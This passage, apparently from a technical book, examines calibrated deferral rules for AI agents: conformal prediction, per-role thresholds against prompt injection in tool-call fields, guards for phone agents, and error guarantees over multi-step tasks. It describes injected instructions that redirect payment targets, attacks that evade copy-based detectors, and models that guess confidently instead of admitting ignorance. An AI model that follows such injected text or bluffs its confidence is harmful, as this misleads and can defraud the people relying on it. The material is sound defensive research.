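Even with a perfect calibration set, the errors can fall unevenly across cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. If they are 4% of patients and the ranges are right for 99% of everyone else, average coverage is still 95%. A patient would want conditional coverage, which means 95% coverage among people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

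In conformal prediction, the 95% doesn't refer to an individual patient, even though the prediction set depends on that patient's details. This dependence makes it easy to mistake the 95% for a guarantee about the patient, as some writers on medicine do. Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends the method as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty".

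If exact cases almost never recur, no method can provide conditional coverage for all possible data and still be useful. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book starts with any invoice and any answer, say a particular invoice for $4,180 and "reject as a duplicate". It compares the real world with an imaginary one that is identical except that, once in a billion times, this exact invoice arrives and the right answer is to reject it as a duplicate. A calibration set of 1,000 invoices would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method would treat the $4,180 invoice the same way in both. In the imaginary world, conditional coverage requires the set for that invoice to contain "reject as a duplicate" with probability at least 1 − α, so the method must include that answer just as often in the real world. The same argument applies to every other answer and every other invoice.

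This means the invoice agent must defer almost always. With α = 5% and three possible answers, each answer can be absent from the set at most 5% of the time, so the set lacks at most 0.15 answers on average. A one-member set lacks two answers, so at most 7.5% of invoices can have a one-member set. This limit applies even if all the invoices are easy, because a method that protects against every possible data set has to be just as cautious on a simple one.

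Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the subgroup is defined. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Only 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if all of them are in one subgroup of 10%, coverage there is 95%. These ranges would be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method valid for all data can produce ranges that are essentially narrower on average. Requiring 95% coverage in every large subgroup is therefore little better than requiring it for every patient.

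### Groups chosen in advance

If the company lists the groups it cares about before it calibrates, it can get the guarantee within each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for split conformal prediction when each group has its own threshold, computed only from that group's calibration cases. The earlier ranking argument still works within a group, because a new foreign invoice is exchangeable with the old foreign ones. A group with no calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so the agent defers on every case in it.

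A separate guarantee for each group requires more data, because the 1/(n + 1) floor applies to each group. A 1% budget in 20 groups needs at least 1,980 checked invoices, 99 in each. If foreign invoices are 1% of the total and the auditor samples at random, finding 99 of them takes about 9,900 checks.

Groups can also overlap, as when an invoice is both foreign and above $5,000. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group, then apply the most cautious threshold among the groups that include the case. They show that the resulting ranges can be nearly as narrow as possible when the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data.

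A group guarantee limits only the average error rate within the group. If the agent does badly on foreign invoices from one country and well on the rest, the limit for foreign invoices can hold while that country's suppliers suffer most of the errors. To set a separate limit for that country, the company has to identify it as a group beforehand. Still, Hullman objects to critics who dismiss conformal prediction as unreliable for subsets of patients, because they often judge the whole family of methods by its simplest method.

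### Local bounds from similar past cases

A company can also make an assumption about the data. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Wang and colleagues instead assume that similar debates have similar error rates.

Three models debate each question for up to four rounds. After each round, a program calculates the average probability that the models give to the leading answer, and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It finds the 128, 256 and 512 calibration debates closest to the current one on these two numbers, and calculates how often the leading answer was right in each group. It subtracts from each rate an allowance for differences between neighbouring debates and another for chance, then uses the highest of the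 three results as a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right. The system answers as soon as this bound reaches 1 − α, and defers to a human if it never does.

Wang and colleagues divide the total budget for wrong answers given without a human into three parts: 3 percentage points for an unlucky calibration set, 2 for information lost when the program reduces a debate to two numbers, and the remainder, α. With a total budget of 15%, α is 10%, so the lower bound must reach 90%.

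At that budget, the system answered 74.9% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions alone and got 98.5% of those right. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it answered 29.8% alone and got 98.0% of those right. It deferred every question on the other four benchmarks. Its errors on questions it answered alone made up at most about 1% of all questions on any benchmark, far below the 15% allowed.

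With a 10% budget, it deferred on every question in every benchmark reported. This follows from the formula. The bound would have to reach 95%, but with 512 neighbours the allowance for chance is almost 8 points, so the bound could not exceed about 92% even if all 512 answers were right.

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on selective risk, which is α plus the 2 points for lost information plus the 3 points divided by the action rate. For MMLU-Pro at the 15% budget, the limit is 10% + 2% + 3%/0.298, or about 22%, and the observed error was 2%. The division makes the limit weaker as the agent acts less often.

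The term "local" is a slight overstatement, because the bound applies to all debates that produce the same two numbers. Those could include a debate about an easy question and one about a question on which all three models share a misconception. The reserve of 2 points is supposed to cover such differences, but no test can establish that it does. When Wang and colleagues compared their two-number summary with a richer one, the largest discrepancy among the questions answered without a human was 2.1 points, slightly more than the reserve. Even the richer summary omits most of the debate.

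The method doesn't pick better cases to answer than an ordinary confidence threshold does. In a comparison on four benchmarks, with larger budgets, a threshold tuned to answer equally often came within half a percentage point of the method's accuracy. The local bound turns a declared budget into a cautious rule without a separate threshold search for each task. However, it defers often and needs a lot of data. Cutting the number of MMLU-Pro calibration cases from 5,319 to 1,329 lowered the action rate from 26.8% to 0.1%.

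### A rare, dangerous field in a tool call

Averaging can also hide errors inside a single action. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields. A payment call might have fields for the account, the amount and a message to the supplier. Text in a supplier's email may properly influence the message, but it should not change the account. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

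In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) sort fields by role. "Target" fields determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or bank account. Other roles include credentials, commands and ordinary content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes. The error rate for a role is the share of its fields that contain a violation and still get past the rule, which makes it an executed-harm rate for fields.

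Target fields make up about 12% of all fields in the data. If the total budget allows violations in 1% of all fields, and all of them fall in target fields, the rate there would be 1%/0.12, or about 8%. In general, a total budget of α allows a rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of the fields. A rule that uses only the total doesn't distinguish violations in bank accounts from violations in harmless text, so to guarantee 1% for targets it must keep the total to 0.12%, even when no attack touches a target field.

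Rahman and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of six language models from 2024 and 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel tasks under attack, and InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections. On InjecAgent, a single threshold with a total budget of 10% held the overall violation rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. The share was smaller on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and the same budget, violations got through in 5.0% of target fields on average over 20 splits of the data, and in 10.5% in a separate run on one split.

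Giving dangerous fields more weight in the total didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried several weightings with a target budget of 1%. Some let through far too many violations, up to 21.2% of target fields, and one reduced task completion to 0.4% on one model.

The paper's own method gives each role a separate budget and threshold. It sets each threshold by applying the conformal risk control formula only to calibration fields of that role. For targets, there were 145 to 531 such fields per model. Each field's score measures how much more its value resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system restores the value from the user's request if there is one, and otherwise rejects the call or defers to a human. With a 2% budget for targets, violations got through in at most 0.2% of target fields on every model.

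The next table compares this with three alternatives, averaged over the six models. The "fixed threshold" is a partial imitation of PACT, a security system that tracks where each field's value came from.

| Rule | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed when flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed when trusted values are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
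| One calibrated threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate calibrated threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate thresholds stopped all the attacks but flagged almost a third of the harmless fields. Deferring on each of these would give the clerk a great deal to read. The fixed threshold let through about 2% of attacks and flagged only 6.6% of harmless fields, and some companies would reasonably prefer it. The completion figures are estimates from recorded runs, so they don't show what an agent would do after someone blocked a call or corrected it.

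The researchers then froze the thresholds and changed the conditions, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. In eight tests with new attacks or a different model, separate thresholds always met the 2% budget for targets and let no violations through. The fixed threshold met it 61% of the time. Most of the benefit came from separating the roles, since thresholds set by role without the conformal formula did equally well in these tests. The zero violation rate suggests the thresholds were stricter than a 2% budget requires, which would help explain the many needless interventions.

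The formula mattered more when the tools were new. For each of the six models, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four task areas and tested on the fourth, holding out each area in turn. Separate calibrated thresholds for each role met the budget in all 24 tests, with a worst rate of 1.5%, but they also flagged 42.2% of harmless fields. Uncalibrated thresholds for each role met the budget in 19 tests, and a single calibrated threshold met it in 12.

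Separate thresholds again let through no violations when the attacker used kinds of attack absent from the calibration data and picked the least detectable of several successful injections. The fixed threshold let through violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields. The test would have been harder if the attacker had been able to run an automated search for text that lowers the score.

A different attack did defeat the score, which relied heavily on spotting text that the agent had copied word for word. When the attacker's exact wording no longer appeared in the material, the score did worse than guessing. A fixed threshold then let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Separate thresholds, recalibrated on labelled examples of the new attack, cut the average to 0.04%, but only by flagging 84% of harmless fields. That many flags would overload the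 clerk, as the random score did in the last section.

The method also relies on correct role labels. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of fields at random, violations in target fields rose to 1.9%, and when they mislabelled 30%, to 4.5%.

These experiments contain far more attacks than ordinary use would. Between 85% and 94% of the target fields were attacked, so the violation rate among all target fields was close to the rate among attacked fields. If attackers reached only 1% of target fields, a rule that let every attack through would meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe a version that calibrates on attacked fields alone and limits the share of attacks that get through, however common attacks are.

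Credentials, such as passwords, were too rare for a guarantee of their own. Certifying a 1% budget with 95% confidence takes about 300 fields, and all six models together produced about 91 credential fields. Each split had between 0 and 22 credential fields for calibration, depending on the model, and the lowest budget these could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for the smallest model. So the researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified a 1% budget for the pool.

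No credential violations got through in the tests, but a limit on the error rate across pooled fields can still hide them. For GPT-4o, credentials make up roughly 3% of a pool of about 500 fields, so a 1% limit on the pool would permit violations in about a third of the credential fields. A company that can't collect more examples could make the agent defer to a human whenever a call contains a credential, which needs no calibration.

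Even a guarantee for every role would cover only the values in the fields. An agent can call the wrong tool, skip a step or put confidential data in the body of an email without using any of the budget.

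## Does a calibrated rule do better than letting the agent decide?

A company could skip calibration and tell the agent to ask the clerk whenever it is unsure. This needs no auditor or checked invoices, but it works only if the agent can estimate its chance of being wrong and weighs that chance correctly against the drawbacks of asking.

### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested both abilities in eight language models from four families. The models made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human choices, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, a lender approved a loan, or a viewer rated one film higher than another. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model whether to act on it or defer to a human.

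The right choice depends on the costs. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a human review, acting with a 25% chance of error costs the same on average as asking. The agent should therefore defer whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. In general the break-even point is

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If the break-even is 75%, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points behaves as if it were 65%. The formula assumes that the human is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a version for an agent that hands over to a stronger model, replacing the 1 in the formula with the stronger model's chance of being right. If that chance is 95%, the break-even drops from 75% to 70%.

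To study separately how models weigh costs, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju usually told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would defer half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100%, which means that on the fitted line they would defer more than half the time even if the rule were always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models was more cautious than the smaller (81% against 56%), but the larger of two GPT-5 models was much less cautious (53% against 91%).

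When the researchers left out the stated accuracy, they inferred each model's estimate of it from how often the model deferred. These implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% compared with an actual 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low for some loans to 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments.

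The researchers then tried to correct two models' behaviour by changing the prompt and the amount of reasoning. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice when an error cost four times as much as a review.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Model reasons for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

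Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and checking whether the result exceeds one. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. But when the prompt didn't state an accuracy, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4, the score fell to between 48% and 68%, because almost any estimate in that range leads the model to act. At a ratio of 50, the made-up accuracy matters little, because the break-even accuracy is 98% and the model defers anyway.

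So the training corrected the arithmetic but couldn't supply the agent's accuracy. An agent that pays invoices isn't told how often it is right about invoices like the current one. The obvious way to find out is to check past cases, so the company still needs something like a calibration set.

### How often leading models guess

Most of the models in that study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the leading models also differ widely in how readily they respond "I don't know" instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a quiz of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. On the rest, the model mostly responds that it doesn't know.

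Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

This rate is close to a missed-deferral rate, with "I don't know" in place of asking a human. Both would be 0% for a model that declined every question. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2, but it still guessed on most of the others.

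The rate can also change sharply between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, before the rise to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company relies on its agent to decide when to ask, a model update may change how often it asks, even if the instructions stay the same. An update also makes a calibrated threshold unreliable, but the company can compute a new one by running the new model on its checked invoices. These rates come from quiz questions, so they don't predict how often a model would pay a doubtful invoice.

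### The same score with and without a guarantee

*Act or Escalate?* did not include a calibrated rule, but Kiyani and colleagues compare their calibrated rule with a model that decides for itself. To isolate the effect of calibration, an experiment has to keep the score fixed and change only how the threshold is chosen. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that hands hard cases to a larger model instead of a human.

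One system classifies conversations by whether they are high-stakes. A probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity as input, makes the first classification with almost no compute. The system can then pass the case to a much larger model. The probe alone was right about 73% of the time, and the target for the probe and larger model together was 80%.

Pona and colleagues compared two ways of finding the threshold that defers the fewest cases while meeting a target of 80% accuracy. The simple method accepts any threshold that reached the target on the calibration cases. The other method, Learn then Test, allows a 10% chance that the calibration set leads to a threshold that misses the target. On new cases, the simple method missed the target in 43.6% of 500 random splits of the data, and Learn then Test in 5.6%.

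The simple method leaves almost no margin for chance variation, and its accuracy on new cases averaged 80.3%. With roughly 555 cases for its test, Learn then Test accepts a threshold only if the observed accuracy is about 82% or more.

Learn then Test gained its extra margin by sending more cases to the larger model, 45.2% against 20.8% for the simple way. In 34% of the splits, no threshold passed the test, so Learn then Test returned no rule. A company in that position would have to check more cases, accept a lower target or leave every decision to the clerk.

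### A guarded phone agent

CORA, a system by Feng and colleagues, uses a calibrated threshold inside a complete agent that operates a phone. The agent proposes a tap, swipe or piece of text, and a second model, the Guardian, scores the risk of harm. Feng and colleagues built the Guardian from a 9-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and trained it on 1,588 examples. Its input includes the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the exact action proposed, since "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" may be next to each other on the same screen. Conformal risk control sets the threshold for the risk score.

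When a score is above the threshold, a third model, the Diagnostician, writes a short explanation and chooses what happens next. If the user has asked for something harmful, it should abort the action. If the screen contains text meant to redirect the agent, it should ask the user to confirm. If the agent has made its own mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient, it should make the agent reflect and try again. Only asking for confirmation defers to a human. The calibrated threshold therefore determines when the agent must pause, but the decision to ask the user is left to the Diagnostician, which is not calibrated.

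To test CORA, Feng and colleagues wrote Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are divided equally among misuse by the user, injected text and the agent's own mistakes. The table gives results on the harmful tasks. The harm rate is the number of harmful steps the system carried out, divided by the total number of steps.

| System | Harm rate | "Goal Achievement Rate" |
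|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, unguarded | 0.40% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, unguarded | 0.84% | 43.33% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, unguarded | 5.73% | 54.55% |
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 3.58% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with a prompt to check itself | 4.30% | 45.45% |
| AutoGLM with a list of forbidden keywords | 24.37% | 47.47% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% |

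The rise in Goal Achievement Rate from 44.4% to 79.8% probably isn't a large gain in completed tasks. The appendix defines the rate as the share of steps that the system carries out. The numbers don't fit that definition, because an agent with no guard should then score close to 100%. All the AutoGLM figures, including CORA's, equal a whole number divided by 99, so they may be counts of tasks by some other standard. On the misuse tasks, achieving the user's goal would itself be harmful.

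CORA had a slightly higher harm rate than the same agent without a guard (4.37% against 3.58%). Among executed steps, its rate was slightly lower (5.34% against 6.42%). These second figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports a lower harm rate among executed steps than among all steps for three other systems, which is arithmetically impossible.

Neither comparison tests the guarantee, which assumes exchangeability. Feng and colleagues deliberately wrote the Phone-Harm tasks independently of their training and calibration data, to see how CORA performs on unfamiliar harm, so the tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration data. The unguarded agent's 3.58% would also have met the 5% budget they used when testing CORA's components, so an agent can stay below 5% here without CORA.

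CORA scored 85.3% on choosing the expected response to a harmful step, compared with 44.2% for the critic and 39.6% for the unguarded agent. But the critic could only block an action or let it through, so it couldn't choose "confirm" or "reflect".

### Catching more by flagging more

False alarms were a bigger problem on MobileRisk, a benchmark of recorded phone sessions from another research group. The published rates imply that CORA and unguarded AutoGLM each judged 204 cases, half of them unsafe. CORA flagged 78 of the 102 unsafe cases, while AutoGLM flagged 45. CORA also flagged 55 of the 102 safe cases, a false-positive rate of 53.9%, while AutoGLM flagged 27 of them.

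Much of this gain comes from flagging more cases of every kind. If AutoGLM had flagged additional cases at random until it had 55 false alarms, as CORA did, it would have caught about 66 unsafe cases. CORA caught 12 more than that because it is better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

Feng and colleagues also report that CORA far outperformed the critic on MobileRisk, with an F1 score of 66% to the critic's 19%. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that were correct. However, the critic's published rates fit a set of 130 cases with only 7 unsafe ones, and when unsafe cases are that rare, a much smaller share of flags tends to be correct. With that mix, CORA's rates would give an F1 score of about 14%, below the critic's.

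CORA rarely interrupted on Phone-Harm's harmless tasks, calling the Diagnostician on 0.42% of steps. On 20 ordinary tasks from AndroidWorld, a test of general phone skills, the agent completed 8 with CORA and 6 without, a difference too small to mean much. The guard added less than a second to an average step of about 20 seconds.

### A dial with a known meaning

Feng and colleagues also tested parts of CORA on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% harm budget. Calibration set the threshold at 0.952. The agent carried out 90.0% of the steps, including harmful ones that made up 2.4% of all steps. With fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, it carried out 85.8% to 89.0% of steps, with harm between 0.6% and 1.9%. All of these thresholds met the budget. With the calibrated threshold, the agent carried out slightly more steps and caused slightly more harm, as it would with any looser threshold on the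 same score.

Calibration helps because the user chooses an error budget instead of a score. A user can't tell from a score of 0.952 that it limits harm to 5%, and another Guardian would need a different score for the same limit. If new cases resemble the calibration set, a company can change the budget from 5% to 1% and know what limit it has set. It must still specify which rate the budget limits. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but their formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed steps.

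Steps that come after the threshold is applied can also push harm above the limit. In a component test that included the Diagnostician, the threshold was again 0.952, but the agent carried out 93.3% of the steps and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the budget. Most likely, the Diagnostician released some actions that the Guardian had blocked. If so, about 36 more steps went ahead than in the earlier test, and about 35 of them were harmful.

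### What takes a better score

A better score can reduce harm without making the agent hand over more decisions. CORA's Goal-Lock component keeps the user's original request fixed and makes the Guardian treat all text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. When Feng and colleagues turned it off, calibration had to lower the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the 5% budget. The harm rate was then 4.2%, and the agent carried out at most 89.2% of steps. With Goal-Lock on, the harm rate was 2.4% and the agent carried out 90.0% of steps.

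Pona and colleagues improved their score by taking the larger model into account. They trained another probe to predict the benefit of asking, which is the probability that the larger model gives to the right answer minus the probability that the first probe gives to it. The predictions were rough, and their rank correlation with the true benefit was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. Still, when the system could hand 35% of cases to the larger model, the new score gave 2.8 points more accuracy than the first probe's uncertainty did.

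The gain was larger, 6.6 points, when the helper was a weak model that did worse than the probe on average. The calibrated rule also stopped deferring cases when deferring no longer helped. With a limit of 80% of cases, it deferred only about 35%, while the older method deferred the full 80%.

High-confidence errors are the hardest to catch, and Shaikh argues that they mainly limit systems of this kind. In one of Pona and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the chatbot explained how to ruin a tyre. The probe confidently judged the conversation low-stakes, so it ranked 100th by uncertainty in a batch of 128. A rule based on uncertainty would have escalated 99 other conversations before this one. The score that predicted the benefit of asking escalated it with a budget of only 20%.

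## Does the guarantee hold over a task of many steps?

A low error rate per step can still mean a high error rate per task. Suppose the invoice agent also reconciles a supplier's account for the year, which takes 50 steps, and each step fails independently 1% of the time. All 50 steps succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the task fails 39.5% of the time.

If the steps are not independent, the company can still add up their separate chances of failure, which gives an upper limit of 50% for the whole task. To lower that limit to 5%, it must allow each step only a 0.1% chance of failure. The 1/(n + 1) floor then requires at least 999 checked cases for each step.

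Agents already work on tasks of about this length. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that also reports original experiments. Some of these use ALFWorld, a benchmark of chores in a simulated house, with a limit of 50 steps per task. One agent averaged 33.5 steps and another 38.3.

### Steps that depend on each other

Knowing each step's error rate exactly isn't enough to calculate the error rate of the task. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, although multiplying the two rates gives a quarter. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds.

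On ALFWorld, errors clustered in the same runs. The researchers counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from the goal, according to a hand-coded planner. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, multiplying the success rates of single steps gave a 49.0% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the observed rate was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the observed rate was 27.4%. Treating steps as independent was therefore too pessimistic, but most long runs still contained an error.

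Multiplying a model's stated confidences can instead overestimate the chance that every step is correct. When Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four questions, its stated confidence in each answer was 90% to 98%, but 73% to 79% of the answers were right. The product of those confidences predicted that 65% to 91% of chains would be entirely correct, but only 29% to 42% were.

Dependence also breaks the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction. At step 12, the invoice agent might compare the bank details with a supplier record it picked in step 2. If it picked the wrong record, every later step looks unlike those in a normal run. A thousand steps from 50 runs are therefore not a thousand exchangeable cases. Comparing step 12 only with step 12 of other runs helps, but then the 999 checked cases must come from 999 separate runs.

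Deferring changes the later steps. If the clerk corrects the supplier at step 3, the agent continues with information it would not have found alone. A calibration set of runs without a clerk contains no examples of the steps that follow such a correction.

### One threshold from the worst step

The remedy is to treat a whole run as one case. Runs on different tasks can be exchangeable even if the steps within each run depend on one another. Ren and colleagues did this in 2023 with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model.

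KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. At each step, the language model writes four possible next actions, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and asks the model for the letter of the right option. It uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that action. The probability of a whole sentence would be a worse measure, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.

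To calibrate the rule, a person labels the right action at every step of each calibration task. The score of an action is one minus its probability, as before. Each task then contributes one number, the highest score among its right actions. If the right actions in a three-step task score 0.10, 0.62 and 0.25, the task's number is 0.62.

With 99 calibration tasks and an error budget of 10%, the usual formula sets the threshold at the 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.85. At every step of a new task, the robot keeps each action that scores at most 0.85 and asks a human unless exactly one remains.

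By exchangeability, the right action at the worst step of the new task scores at most 0.85 with probability at least 90%. In that case the right actions at all other steps do too, so every prediction set in the task contains the right action. The chance that any set misses it is therefore at most 10% over the entire task, however many steps there are. The robot can apply the 0.85 threshold one step at a time, without seeing the whole task first. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also calibrates on whole sequences, for a robot that consults a vision-language model several times per task.

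With a 5% error budget, this method needs at least 19 calibration tasks instead of 999. It needs at least 59 for the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence for the calibration set actually drawn. The rule for each step isn't necessarily looser, though. If a task has 50 independent steps, each prediction set must still contain the right action about 99.9% of the time for the whole task to reach 95%. The threshold can be looser when doubtful steps cluster in the same tasks, because only the worst step in each task counts.

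### What the robot experiment found

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes. The instructions revealed only some of those tastes, so the robot often had to ask. The target was to complete 75% of tasks.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
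| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated prediction sets | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The 74% is close to the target, but it comes from 50 trials, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 84%. With KnowNo, the robot asked for less help than with the uncalibrated method, which the researchers had tuned to have the same rate of planning errors. It still asked for help in 46 of its 50 trials.

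The chance of asking for help at least once grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of an error does. With a 58% chance of asking at each of three independent steps, a robot would ask in 93% of trials, and the observed rate was almost exactly that. An agent with a 50-step task would interrupt someone in 92% of tasks even if it deferred on only 5% of steps. A company should therefore ask for the action rate per task as well as per step.

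The guarantee also relies on a human who always picks the right action from the set. At each step, either the robot acts correctly alone, the human picks the right action, or the set lacks the right action. In the first two cases, the run stays on the path that the calibration labels describe, where every earlier step was correct. The third case counts as a failure, and the budget limits how often it happens. But the robot may keep acting after such a failure, and the guarantee does not limit how much further damage it does.

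When several actions are acceptable, Ren and colleagues ask the human to choose the one that the model ranks highest, because the calibration followed those choices. If the human picks a different acceptable action, the proof no longer covers the run.

The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the experiment, 76% of plans were right and 74% of tasks succeeded. For an invoice agent, these assumptions would fail if a scan were misread or the payment system dropped a digit.

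### Calibrating on how the run turned out

Labelling a right action at every step is practical for a task with three toys on a table, but harder for an office task that can be done well in many ways. The agent might look up the purchase order before or after the supplier, or skip the order because an email contains the same information. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined in such tasks, so it uses the success of the whole run as the label.

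Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to complete runs. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1. For a document search, the score could be one minus the confidence that the document supports the answer. For a tool call, it could reflect an error message or disagreement between tools. They combine the step scores S₁, S₂, … into a score for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

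where T is the number of steps. Three steps that score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 give 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.35. If the step scores were true and independent failure probabilities, this would be the probability of at least one failure. The guarantee doesn't need them to be.

An auditor later marks which steps actually failed, and one failed step makes the run a failure. The system accepts a run if its score is at or below the threshold and otherwise intervenes, for example by searching again or deferring to a human. The threshold is the largest one for which

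(failed calibration runs accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This is the earlier formula with runs in place of payments. If complete runs are exchangeable, the system accepts a failed run on at most a fraction α of tasks, on average over calibration sets. This holds however the steps within a run depend on one another.

### Failures that the final answer hides

A check of final answers can miss errors earlier in the run. Suppose the system accepts 800 of 1,000 invoice runs. The final payment is visibly wrong in 8 of them. In another 40, the payment looks right, but the agent relied on an expired contract. Opoku and Banahene express the relationship as

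accepted failures = accepted runs with a wrong final answer + accepted runs with only an earlier failure.

In the example, that is 8 + 40 = 48 runs, or 4.8% of the total. Checking only the final answers would give a rate of 0.8%, so the rule could pass under a 1% budget.

The proof follows directly from counting earlier mistakes as failures. Whether they should count depends on the task. The company may not care if the agent consulted the wrong page but paid the right amount to the right account, but if the agent relied on an expired contract, the amount may be wrong without anyone noticing until the next audit.

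Strictly, only the labels must take earlier steps into account, though Opoku and Banahene conclude that the score must too. If the auditor counts reliance on an expired contract as a failure, conformal risk control meets the budget even with a score based on the final answer alone, but the agent then has to defer more often. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also uses earlier steps in its score, computing confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to its own text at every step.

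### An early alarm

ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm that can stop a run early. The program keeps a number that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each step. The factor is above 1 if the step's risk exceeds the budget by enough, and below 1 otherwise. The guarantee requires the factor to average at most 1 in acceptable runs, whatever happened earlier. The chance that the number ever reaches 20 in such a run is then at most 1 in 20, however often the program checks, so the alarm is anytime-valid.

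The guarantee limits only false alarms. An alarm that never went off would meet it, and the experiments don't measure how many bad runs the alarm catches or how early. The calculation also uses each step's risk as the step happens, but the auditor's labels arrive later. In practice, the alarm therefore has to use scores, and its limit on false alarms depends on how those scores behave in acceptable runs.

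### What the tool-use experiments found

Opoku and Banahene calibrated their rules under stable conditions, then made the tasks harder by using worse searches and less reliable tools. The next table shows the share of these harder tasks in which the system accepted a failed run, against a target of 8%. SQuAD is a public collection of questions about short passages. The last column shows the results with a correction for changed conditions, which gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones.

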